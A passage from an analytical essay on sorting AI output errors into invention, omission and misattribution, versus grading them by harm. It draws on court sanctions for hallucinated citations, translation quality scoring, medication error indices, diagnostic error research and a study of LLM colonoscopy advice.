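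This reasoning is about authors and may not apply to the systems they use. For a scribe or a research tool, the equivalent claim would be that systems that invent references also make more errors of other kinds. The forensic reports that Das and colleagues tested are a small counterexample, since Qwen had more invalid citations than Gemini but fewer bad claims.

The rule's reliance on proof is also a weakness. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). An author could remove the clearest evidence of carelessness by running a reference checker, without reading the rest of the paper.

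### Sanctions in court

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that by October one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Charlotin distinguishes fabricated authority, false quotations and misrepresented authority. By the definitions used here, the first two are inventions, although a false quotation often has a real case attached to it. Misrepresented authority is mostly misattribution, where the case is real but doesn't support the claim. These six entries show how much the outcomes vary:

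| Case | Fabricated | False quotes | Misrepresented | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | 10 | 1 | 7 | $5,000 fine, letters to the client and judges |
| *Iovino*, 2024 | 2 | 2 | 1 | No sanction, but transcript sent to bar authorities |
| *Coomer v. Lindell*, 2025 | 4 | 2 | 5 | $6,000 in sanctions |
| *McNae v. ARAG*, 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Filing struck, $100 |
| *LaRoche v. Sterett*, 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Lawyer must file the order in all pending Vermont Superior Court cases |
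| *Matter of Matos*, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Public censure |

No study found so far compares sanctions across the categories, and six cases are too few to replace one. They do show that courts don't always punish fabrication most severely. Charlotin records that on 13 November 2025, the date of the last three decisions in the table, a court publicly censured a lawyer for misrepresentation alone, while a litigant without a lawyer had to pay $100 for two fabrications. Charlotin's entries for *Coomer* and *Iovino* both contain all three types of error, but only one of the cases ended in a sanction.

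How people respond to being caught also matters. In *Mata*, the lawyers at first stood by the fake cases and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge made clear that he was punishing this decision to "double down" as well as the original error.

Courts often punish several types of error together. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* reports that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed more than $100,000 in sanctions on two lawyers for briefs that misrepresented the record, cited non-existent cases and cited real ones for points they did not discuss. Another judge fined a lawyer $1,000 for seven quotations that were misrepresented or absent from the original rulings. According to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a clerk had found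 fabricated quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it.

New verification rules have a similar scope. Florida's Supreme Court now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, and the State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers. Both cover invented authorities and at least some misattribution, but neither covers the omission of a relevant case.

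### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that, by default, models should not mislead people, either by making intentionally untrue statements ("lies of commission") or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding ("lies of omission").

OpenAI ranks a lie of omission as less bad than a lie of commission, but only for cases where an honest answer would reveal confidential information. For those cases, the order from best to worst is a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission and revealing the secret. A separate ranking for uncertain answers, which is more relevant to everyday errors, places no answer above a hedged wrong answer and puts a confident wrong answer last. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026,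 and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention either ranking.

Both rankings place silence above falsehood, which fits the view that invention is worse than omission, but they give little support to a lenient limit on omissions that the reader can't see. The missing allergy in the clinical note is neither a deliberate omission nor an open refusal to answer. A user who gets no answer knows that something is missing, whereas the doctor reading the note sees nothing unusual.

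### Rules that reward leaving things out

A rule that penalises only invented content gives vendors a reason to make their systems output less. An AI scribe that drops every low-confidence finding will invent fewer findings but miss more real ones. Authors and lawyers can respond to such a rule by citing less.

Whether this trade reduces harm depends on the weights. In the earlier example with equal harm grades, an omission left 3.5 times as much uncaught harm as an invention, so the rule would have to prevent more than 3.5 inventions for each omission it caused. With the higher harm grade for inventions, it would have to prevent only slightly more than one invention per omission.

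The objection applies only to rules that limit invention alone, since separate rules for all three types of error would limit omissions too. But the limit on omissions is the hardest to enforce, because it requires a list of the facts in the source. If a regulator starts with the limit on invention, which is easier to enforce, and never adds one on omissions, the objection still applies.

### Errors that nobody can point to

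Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most frequent type of error in court records, but in the scribe audits with human reviewers, omissions made up more than half of all errors. Legal briefs and clinical notes differ, but part of the contrast must come from how people find the errors. A judge can show that a cited case doesn't exist by searching for it, but to show that a brief missed a case, the judge has to know about the case already and explain why it mattered.

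Misrepresentation may be underreported for a similar reason. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a taxonomy from real filings and found that automated checkers struggled with the subtler categories. More broadly, UNC Law Library points out that the public sees only the cases in which somebody was caught and the court reported it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* therefore proposes that evaluations of legal AI examine the authority a model omits as well as the authority it cites.

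So the attention that courts and arXiv give to invention is weak evidence that it does more harm. Ease of proof is a good reason to punish invention first, because a ban or a fine falls on a particular person, who deserves clear evidence, and a non-existent case is very clear evidence. But a hospital choosing a scribe only needs to know how often it leaves things out, and doesn't have to prove who was at fault for any single omission. The hospital can estimate that rate by running test consultations in which it already knows what the patient said.

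## The case for grading harm instead of type

A hospital that ran those test consultations would find that errors of the same type can differ greatly in importance. Leaving out a penicillin allergy and leaving out the weekday a cough began are both omissions, but only the first is likely to harm the patient. Inventions vary too, and the doctors in the scribe test by Draper and colleagues rated fewer than one in five of them as serious. A strict limit on inventions would therefore mostly stop the milder ones. The alternative is to ignore the type and grade each error by its consequence, much as translation agencies and hospitals already do for other kinds of error.

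### Translation errors

Many translation agencies score work with the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for both human and machine translation. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the procedure. An evaluator marks every error in a sample and records its type, such as omission, addition or mistranslation, and its severity. Each severity level has a default number of penalty points:

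| Severity | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable or reliable the text is |
| Major | 5 | Serious effect on meaning or use |
| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm |

The penalty for the sample is

$$\text{penalty} = \sum \text{number of errors} \times \text{severity points} \times \text{type weight}$$

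The type weight is 1 by default, so the type of an error has no effect on the score unless the user changes it.

Suppose a translator turns this 40-word English leaflet into Spanish: "Take one tablet twice a day after meals. Do not take this medicine if you are pregnant. Keep the box away from light. The tablets are white and round. Ask your pharmacist if you have any questions about this medicine."

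Translated back into English, the Spanish version reads: "Take one tablet twice a day before meals. Keep the box away from light and heat. The tablets are round. Ask your pharmacist if you have any questions about this medicine."

| Error | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pregnancy warning | Omission | Critical | 25 |
| "Before meals" instead of "after meals" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
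| "And heat" | Addition | Minor | 1 |
| No mention that the tablets are white | Omission | Minor | 1 |

The total is 32 points. Two of the four errors are omissions, but one costs 25 times as much as the other.

Evaluators often convert the points to a rate per thousand words, so the leaflet's 32 points in 40 words become 800. Lommel and colleagues use a limit of 10 in one example, and suggest that a buyer might accept 5 for a legal text and 28 for users' technical advice to each other. The leaflet would fail at any of these limits even without its two worst errors, because the two minor ones alone give a rate of 50. Lommel and colleagues also quote a large buyer of translations that found this kind of scoring too harsh on very short samples and too lenient on very long ones. The buyer would fail a single page for one major mistranslation, but it wanted to fail a seven-page sample for three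 or four, not seven.

Many organisations also fail a translation automatically if it contains one critical error, so the missing pregnancy warning would settle the matter.

Severity depends on what the text is for. *Preliminary Stage*, part of a tutorial on MQM, explains that the same error can be critical in one project and minor in another. The missing word "white" hardly matters in the leaflet, but it could be critical in a guide for telling tablets apart. Lommel and colleagues recommend that the points rise exponentially with severity, but users can choose their own values.

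### Medication errors

The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, an American body, publishes an index that sorts medication errors by what happened to the patient and doesn't record their type. The current version, NCC MERP (2022), has nine categories:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error did not reach the patient |
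| C | An error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one |
| G | The error may have contributed to permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
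| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death |

The same mistake can fall into almost any of these categories. Suppose a second doctor relies on the note that omits the allergy and prescribes penicillin. If the pharmacist stops the prescription, the error belongs in category B. If the patient takes the drug and has no reaction, it belongs in C. A rash that needs treatment puts it in E, and a reaction that requires a ventilator puts it in H.

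NCC MERP adopted the index to help hospitals track errors consistently, according to a notice from the council. The index therefore works best after an error, when someone knows how the patient fared.

### Errors or injuries

In April 2002 the medical journal *JAMA* published two opposing articles about what patient safety efforts should focus on. In one of them, *Patient Safety Efforts Should Focus on Medical Errors*, Robert McNutt and colleagues discussed a patient who died because a computer system was not working. They suggested that errors in policy-making and organisation are prime causes of injury, so preventing injuries means finding those errors.

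Peter Layde and colleagues argued for studying injuries instead of errors, whether or not anybody made a mistake. Layde gave three reasons in Healthcare Risk Management's *Injury prevention model may improve patient safety* (2002). Physicians reading the same record may disagree about whether an error occurred. Many injuries, such as preventable side effects of a drug, involve no error. And people become defensive when accused of one. Layde preferred to trace the chain of causes behind an injury and correct the weakest link, which might not be a person. His model was road safety. Teaching people about drunk driving had done little to reduce deaths, but combining education with safer cars and highways had reduced them sharply.

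The two sides were closer than their titles suggest, since both looked for causes beyond the individual clinician. Later researchers moved towards measuring harm. One reason, according to *Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events*, is that early studies found that relatively few errors led to harm. *Excess Mortality Caused by Medical Injury* treats focusing on outcomes as a complement to studying errors.

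The finding that few errors lead to harm supports both sides. It means that an error count is a poor measure of injury, but also that errors provide far more data than injuries do. A hospital deciding whether to release a scribe has no injuries to study yet, so it has to start from errors and estimate the harm they could do.

### Harmful errors in colonoscopy advice

Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues made such an estimate in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (2026). They gave language models a hospital's written patient instructions and had each model play both the patient and the coach in 250 dialogues. A physician, a medical resident and a medical student then checked 50 dialogues from each of four models, all now old.

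The raters called an error harmful if following the advice could plausibly lead to poor bowel preparation, a breach of medication or fasting rules, or a cancelled procedure.

| Model | Errors | Harmful errors | Harmful share of errors | Responses with a harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 11 | 64.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 11 | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 30 | 51.7% | 12.7% |
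| Mistral Large | 114 | 37 | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Of the models compared, o3 has the highest harmful share of errors and Mistral Large the lowest, yet o3 made 11 harmful errors and Mistral Large made 37. The number of harmful errors is the better guide for choosing between them, because those are the errors patients face. If o3 stopped making its six harmless errors, its harmful share would rise to 100% even though its advice had improved.

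Like these figures, the overall error rate puts o3 well ahead of Mistral Large, but it can exaggerate the difference between models. Mistral Large made 6.7 times as many errors as o3 but only 3.4 times as many harmful ones. It also made almost twice as many errors as Llama, yet nearly the same share of each model's responses contained a harmful error. GPT-4.1 had a higher error rate than o3, but each made 11 harmful errors.

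A simulated safety filter made the error rate even less informative. The filter used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to check each response, and replaced any judged wrong with a message telling the patient to contact their provider. With the filter, Mistral Large had an error in 10.8% of its responses and a harmful error in 4.4%, compared with 5.2% and 3.9% for o3. So Mistral Large still had about twice the error rate but almost the same rate of harmful responses. The comparison leaves out the burden of sending patients to their provider unnecessarily, which Kaumenova and colleagues think could make such a filter counterproductive.

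The raters' examples also show how much harm can vary within one type. Omission was the most common type of error overall. Some omissions were harmful, such as not telling patients that they needed a driver. In another case, the model didn't say that instant ramen should contain low-fibre noodles, but the experts considered this unimportant because most instant ramen already does.

The sample is small. If the errors are independent, 11 harmful errors out of 17 are compatible with a true share from about 41% to 83%. Kaumenova and colleagues report how well the raters agreed on whether a response was correct, but not how well they agreed on whether an error was harmful.

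### Predicting harm before release

No real patient followed the colonoscopy advice, so the raters had to predict what would have happened. Anyone who grades harm before release has to make the same kind of prediction. By contrast, a reviewer can usually identify an error's type from the output and its sources.

Researchers have adapted the medication index to deal with this. In *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, a study plan for British hospitals, reviewers rate how likely an error would have been to harm the patient if nobody had intercepted it. The harm grade in the formula for uncaught harm works similarly.

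A grader's estimate of an error's potential harm depends on which future the grader imagines. Leaving a penicillin allergy out of a medical record does no harm if the patient never needs penicillin, but it could kill a patient who does. A grader who considers the worst plausible case will call the omission critical, while one who considers the most likely case may call it minor. The grading rules therefore have to specify which case graders should use.

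### Outcomes and luck

A hospital that graded AI scribes by actual injuries instead of predicted harm would reward luck. If one in every hundred missing allergies leads to an injury, a scribe that leaves out 100 allergies still has a 37% chance of injuring nobody.

Safety managers have a principle called "just culture" for the same problem in judging staff. It bases discipline on what a person did, regardless of how much harm resulted. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, described the concept in 2001 in a paper that PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007) calls seminal. According to a PSNet summary, he distinguished human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. Hospitals used to discipline people often because a patient did badly, and tolerate the most serious behaviour if nobody got hurt. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) calls this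 "severity bias".

An AI scribe has no claim to fair treatment, though the clinician who signs its notes does. But the problem with grading errors by their outcomes applies to software as well, since two identical omissions provide the same evidence about a scribe even if only one of them injures somebody. Grading potential harm solves this by giving both omissions the same grade. Just culture is therefore an argument against grading actual outcomes, but only a weak argument against grading harm in general.

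### Disagreement between graders

Potential harm is a matter of judgement, so different graders may give different answers. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agree no more often than they would by chance.

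Suppose two graders each call 20% of errors serious and the rest minor. If they graded at random, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of errors. Kappa is therefore only 0.19 if they actually agree on 74% of errors, and 0.66 if they agree on 89%.

Fox and colleagues found values close to both of these. Two language models that graded the importance of the same clinical details without a written rubric agreed at a kappa of 0.177, while two models that used one agreed at 0.662. The rubric may not explain the whole increase, because the second test also used a different pair of models and a larger set of details. But the rubric clearly changed the grades. One model family's grades with the rubric agreed with its grades without it at a kappa of only 0.39, and the models graded more severely when they used it.

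Both models could make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the rubric is right. Two clinicians, one an author of the study, provided a better check by using the rubric to grade separate sets of findings from the scribe census. Their grades matched the existing ones on 25 of 32 findings and were never more than one grade away.

A single grade can still matter a lot when penalty points rise steeply with severity. If a second evaluator graded the missing pregnancy warning as major instead of critical, the leaflet's penalty would fall from 32 to 12 points, and the automatic fail would no longer apply.

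Raters may agree more when the grades are coarser. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 people sorted 27 scenarios with the medication index, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61. Kappa rose to 0.74 after the researchers merged the nine categories into six, although the confidence intervals overlap widely.

Type labels are also subject to disagreement. Lommel and colleagues report that linguists disagree about an error's type, its severity and even which words it covers. Training can make judgments of both type and severity more reliable. For *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, three pharmacists practised on the same patient records before collecting data on prescribing errors. Their lowest kappa scores for agreement were 0.77 for type and 0.76 for severity.

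### Recording type and weighting by harm

A hospital can record both the type and the severity of each error. W3C's *MQM Terminology* lists type, severity and root cause as separate attributes. The hospital could use severity to decide whether to release an AI scribe, and type to tell the vendor what to fix.

Giving all error types the same weight removes most of the vendor's incentive to argue about types. MQM counts a hallucination by a translation program as a kind of mistranslation. This classification would be contentious if each type had its own limit, but it doesn't affect the score when all types have the same weight. Vendors would probably argue about severity instead, since moving an error down one grade removes at least 80% of its points.

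Giving error types unequal weights can count harm twice. A worked example in *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025) gives one type a weight of 2, so the penalty for two major errors of that type is 20 points instead of 10. If the user chose this weight because errors of that type tend to be more harmful, the severity grade already reflects that harm.

A type weight makes more sense when it reflects something that severity leaves out, such as how often reviewers miss errors of that type. If reviewers catch 30% of omissions and 80% of inventions, as the earlier example assumed, the weights would be 0.7 and 0.2. A major omission would then count for 3.5 points and a major invention for 1 point.

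A weighted total also treats 25 minor errors as equal to one critical error, so an AI scribe that misspells 25 street names scores as badly as one that omits a dangerous allergy. An automatic fail for critical errors avoids this, but a test may miss these errors if they are rare. By the rule of three, 300 notes without a critical error are still compatible with a true rate of up to 1%.

Grading every error also takes expert time. A hospital without enough of it could give each error the average harm grade for its type, using figures from clinical studies, but type would then be a proxy for harm again. That may be good enough for a large sample of notes, because errors milder than average will roughly offset those that are worse. It would be much less reliable for deciding what to do about a single error, such as a missing allergy.

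## What medicine learned from sorting diagnostic errors

Medicine has the longest experience of sorting errors by type. A doctor diagnoses a patient by drawing a conclusion from the history, examination findings and test results, and other people act on that conclusion, much as an AI system turns evidence into a report. Researchers have been classifying diagnostic errors for more than twenty years. They have learned a lot about where doctors fail, but it is less clear that patients have benefited.

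### Missed, wrong and delayed diagnoses

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) defines a diagnosis as missed if nobody ever makes it, wrong if a doctor makes a different diagnosis first, and delayed if enough information for it was available earlier. The same diagnosis can fit two of these definitions. If doctors treat a man for pneumonia for a week before they find the clot in his lung, his diagnosis is both wrong and delayed.

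These labels describe the result but don't show what to fix, so Graber and colleagues also sorted errors by cause. A no-fault error can happen when a disease presents unusually. System-related errors come from problems in the organisation, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures. Cognitive errors come from how the doctor gathers and weighs information.

The study covered 100 cases found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. Seven cases were purely no-fault, and the other 93 had 548 contributing factors, an average of 5.9 per case. System factors contributed to 65 cases and cognitive factors to 74, so 46 cases must have had both.

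The most common single cause was premature closure, where a doctor stops considering alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was uncommon, although *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* cites other studies that found it more important than bias.

It is hard to base rules on the causes of errors because the causes overlap. When six factors contribute to an error, counting them doesn't show whether removing one would have prevented it.

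### Where the diagnosis went wrong

In *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009) asked physicians to describe diagnostic errors they had made or seen, and 583 of the 669 reports were usable. They sorted the errors using their Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) taxonomy, first by the step in diagnosis that failed and then by what went wrong there.

Testing accounted for 44% of the errors and the doctor's assessment for 32%. History taking and physical examination accounted for 10% each, and referral for 3%. The most common specific fault, at 19%, was failing to consider the diagnosis or considering it too late.

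The physicians also rated how serious each error was, which allows a rough check of whether type predicts harm. Assessment errors made up 32% of all errors but 43% of the 162 major ones, which involved death, permanent disability or a nearly life-threatening event. About 37% of assessment errors were major, compared with 27% of testing errors and 17% of the rest. So the type gives some information about harm, but most errors at every step were not major. Schiff and colleagues suspect that physicians confused the seriousness of the error with the seriousness of the disease.

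The labels were only moderately reliable. When two investigators independently sorted 60 cases, their agreement on which step had failed had a kappa of 0.58, no better than the 0.61 for grading medication errors by outcome. Some cases have no obvious label. If a doctor never thinks of anaemia and so never orders a blood count, the error belongs to both assessment and testing. Schiff and colleagues chose a primary cause for each case, but 31% of the cases also had a secondary one.

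### Findings not seen and findings misread

Diagnostic errors are easier to study in radiology because the image is kept, so a reviewer can check later whether the finding was visible. In *Fool me twice*, Kim and Mansfield (2014) reviewed 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses from a US Army medical centre and found 1,269 errors.

| What happened | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The reader missed a visible finding (under-reading) | 42% |
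| The reader stopped looking after finding something else | 22% |
| The reader relied too much on an earlier report | 6% |
| The finding lay outside the area the reader was studying | 7% |
| The reader saw the finding but gave it the wrong cause | 9% |
| The reader saw the finding but didn't know what it meant | 3% |
| The reader gave a finding too much weight (over-reading) | 1% |
| Other | about 10% |

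*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) groups the first three rows as failures to detect a finding, which make up 70% of the errors. In another 13%, the reader saw the finding but misjudged it.

These figures depend heavily on the denominator. *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024) reports under-reading in 82% of examinations in the same series, which is a share of examinations rather than of errors. The average examination had nearly two errors, so both figures are right.

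The 1% for over-reading is misleading for another reason. Kim and Mansfield started from delayed diagnoses, and a false alarm about a healthy patient doesn't delay a diagnosis. When Huhtanen and colleagues checked the reports on 1,006 radiographs, they found 67 missed findings and 32 false ones, according to the *Correction* to their 2023 study. About a third of the errors were therefore false alarms. An audit of AI scribes that started from patients' complaints could similarly undercount some errors, since patients are unlikely to complain about a normal examination finding that the scribe invented.

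### How well the medical types fit

Some diagnostic errors match the three types of evidence error closely, and others don't match any of them.

| Diagnostic error | Closest type | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Visible finding not reported | Missed evidence | Good |
| Test never ordered | None | The evidence didn't exist yet |
| Two patients' samples swapped | Misattributed evidence | Good |
| Real finding given the wrong cause | Misattributed evidence | Partial, because the mistake is in the reasoning |
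| False alarm | Invented evidence | Partial, because there is usually something on the image |
| Delayed diagnosis | None | Describes when, not what |

One case that Schiff and colleagues collected is a clear misattribution. Staff mixed up the blood results of two patients with the same name, so doctors missed one patient's kidney failure.

Invention has no good match among diagnostic errors. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* describes over-reading as noticing an abnormality and giving it more clinical value than it deserves. A radiologist who over-reads misjudges something that is on the image, whereas the scribe that wrote "chest clear on examination" after a phone call recorded an examination that never happened. The DEER taxonomy has a category for swapped samples and several for missed information, but none for a finding that nobody made. Medicine's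 experience is therefore good evidence about omission, some evidence about misattribution and almost none about invention.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Doctors often have to act before they are sure. Almost fifty years ago, Pauker and Kassirer worked out how sure a doctor needs to be. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) explains their argument.

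Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Treating a healthy patient costs F more than leaving that patient alone, and failing to treat an ill patient costs M more than treating. These costs can include side effects and worry as well as money. If the doctor treats, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p)F. If the doctor doesn't treat, it is pM. Treatment is the better choice when

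$$pM > (1-p)F \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for treating is 1/(1 + 9), or a 10% chance of disease. Suppose 100 patients each have an 8% chance of the disease, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm. Treating nobody leads to 8 misses, or 72 units of harm, while treating everybody leads to 92 false alarms, or 92 units. At a 12% chance, treating nobody does 108 units of harm and treating everybody does 88, so treating is better.

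Harms like these are hard to put into numbers, so Nixon and colleagues apply the formula by working backwards from the probability of illness. They describe a 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, whose chance of developing symptoms is about 6%. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her is at least about 16 times (0.94/0.06) as bad as treating her unnecessarily. They judge that it isn't, and recommend waiting.

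The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the probability. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study of 553 medical practitioners, which found that overestimating the chance of disease was widespread. Doctors who overestimate it will cross a 10% threshold too often, even if they have weighed the consequences correctly.

A regulator who wanted to borrow this rule for AI would first need to know the harm that each type of error does.

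### Why accuracy misleads

Sensitivity is the share of ill people that a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it correctly clears. Accuracy combines them according to how common the disease is. If a share π of the people tested are ill,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

When 1% of people are ill, specificity counts for 99 times as much as sensitivity in a test's overall error rate. If misses are worse than false alarms, a screening programme needs a measure that gives more weight to sensitivity.

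Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. A useless test that clears everybody is 99% accurate. A radiologist with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% misses 10 cancers and raises 495 false alarms, and is therefore about 95% accurate. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the useless test does 900 units of harm and the radiologist does 585.

Accuracy can hide poor sensitivity in real services too. In *Reducing risk in the emergency department*, radiographers gave a first opinion on 6,290 examinations. Their average accuracy was 92.0% and their specificity was 98.4%, but their sensitivity was 71.1%, so they missed more than a quarter of the abnormal cases. These figures imply that about 23% of the examinations were abnormal. If only 5% had been, the same radiographers would have been 97% accurate while missing the same share of abnormal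 cases.

A screening programme needs standards for both sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of normal cases cleared), because a reader could score perfectly on the first by recalling every woman for more tests, or on the second by recalling nobody. Between these extremes, a reader who becomes more willing to call an image suspicious will find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme* (Chen, Dong and Gale, 2014) therefore reports both errors for British breast-screening readers. On sets of deliberately difficult cases, they raised false alarms on 15.55% of the normal cases and missed 16% of the cancers.

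The same arithmetic applies to an AI scribe. If drug allergies make up 1% of the facts in a hospital's consultations, a scribe that leaves out every allergy can still capture 99% of the facts. A separate limit on all omissions wouldn't help, because the scribe's omission rate would be only 1%. The hospital would need to measure how many allergies the scribe captures.

### Whether sorting improved care

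Some remedies aimed at a particular kind of error have worked. In *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (2019), Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues screened 2,431 articles and found 26 studies of audit or communication strategies in real clinical settings. Nine were randomised trials, and the strategy reduced errors in six of them.

In one randomised trial on delayed diagnoses, a program searched health records for signs of cancer that nobody had followed up, and patients got their tests sooner. A children's trauma team looked for missed injuries by examining every patient again each day, and delays in diagnosis fell. To catch misread images, an emergency department had a radiologist check each doctor's reading within 12 hours and discussed common mistakes every month, and its error rate fell. Neither the trauma team nor the emergency department had a randomised control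 group.

Misattribution may be the easiest type to prevent. *Interventions to reduce the incidence of medical error and its financial burden* describes radiology checks that included confirming the patient's identity and the correct side of the body. Errors fell from 9 in 32,982 examinations, or 0.03%, to 0.005%.

Supplying missed evidence doesn't always help. In another randomised trial in the review by Abimanyi-Ochom and colleagues, emergency patients filled in a questionnaire that often detected psychiatric conditions, but doctors who received the results still rarely diagnosed or treated them. Automatic alerts about abnormal laboratory results also didn't ensure that anyone acted in time.

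None of these studies compares hospitals that sort their errors with hospitals that only count them. A doctor could think of a remedy such as checking a patient's name without first classifying errors. The trials show that targeted remedies can work, but not that classifying errors improved care.

Few hospitals use the classifications, which is part of the problem. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools such as DEER are still used mostly in research, because reviewing charts takes time and clinical skill. Dedicated programmes to reduce diagnostic error remain uncommon.

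Classifying errors also leads to inconsistent conclusions about what to fix first. *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients Under Investigation* estimates that eliminating problems with clinical assessment could prevent 79% of diagnostic errors in patients with suspected COVID-19. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Diagnostic errors tied to patient harm*, the figure was 21.4%. The two studies covered different patients, but the 79% may also be high because a faulty assessment is nearly the same thing as a diagnostic error. When the COVID-19 study's model excluded assessment, fixing any one of history taking, examination or testing appeared to prevent 20% to 37% of errors.

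National figures are too uncertain to show whether care improved. *Framing diagnostic error* cites American estimates ranging from 40,000 to 4 million cases a year. It also cites an estimate that 5.7% of emergency department visits involve a diagnostic error, while preventable serious harm affects 0.3% of patients. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, attributes 17.5% of health spending to diagnostic error and overdiagnosis, but Khan and colleagues point out that such estimates rest on broad projections. The field still has no agreed definition of a diagnostic error, and only some definitions include a correct diagnosis that nobody told the patient about.

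### Hindsight

Counting misses is also difficult because reviewers usually know how the case ended. People who know an outcome tend to believe they would have predicted it, which is called hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a study of women with breast cancer whose earlier mammograms had raised no alarm. Reviewers who didn't know about the cancer saw signs of it on 41% of the earlier images, compared with 75% for reviewers who knew. Knowing the outcome would therefore add 34 apparent misses per 100 such cases.

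*Errors in Radiology* (Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the children's book *Where's Wally?* Wally is hard to find, but once you know where he is, it is hard to see how anyone could miss him.

Experts disagree with their own earlier judgments as well as with their colleagues'. Brady reports that three experienced radiologists did blinded rereadings of 60 abdominal and pelvic scans, half of which they had originally read themselves. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' readings and 32% of their own.

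An audit of AI omissions is open to the same bias. A reviewer who knows that a patient later reacted to penicillin will probably call the missing allergy an obvious error, while one who doesn't know may consider it minor. Fixing a list of required facts in advance, as in the forensic study by Das and colleagues, partly avoids this problem. A second reviewer could write a list independently to show how much its contents depend on who writes it.

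### Human causes

The cost threshold, the separate measures and the need for blinded review carry over to AI because they don't depend on who made the error, but many of the causes that medicine has identified don't apply. Pesapane and colleagues cite a study of radiology trainees on 12-hour overnight shifts in which 29% of errors happened in the last two hours, which make up only 17% of the shift. In another experiment, 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules on scans into which researchers had inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% failed to notice it. An AI scribe doesn't get tired, so rest breaks won't reduce its omissions, and a checklist that helps a distracted radiologist may not help a program.

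Relying too much on an earlier report is different, because a program that can read old notes may also repeat their errors. Pesapane and colleagues advise radiologists to interpret the images before reading the previous report. To test whether its scribe needs a similar rule, a hospital could plant a few errors in the old notes, then run the same consultations with and without those notes.

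## Whether harm differs by type in clinical AI

Several studies of clinical AI have recorded both the type of each error and how serious it could be, so they may provide the figures needed to set a harm-based threshold for AI. Their findings differ on which type is worse, partly because they tested different tasks and partly because their graders expected different things from the output.

### Notes written from conversations

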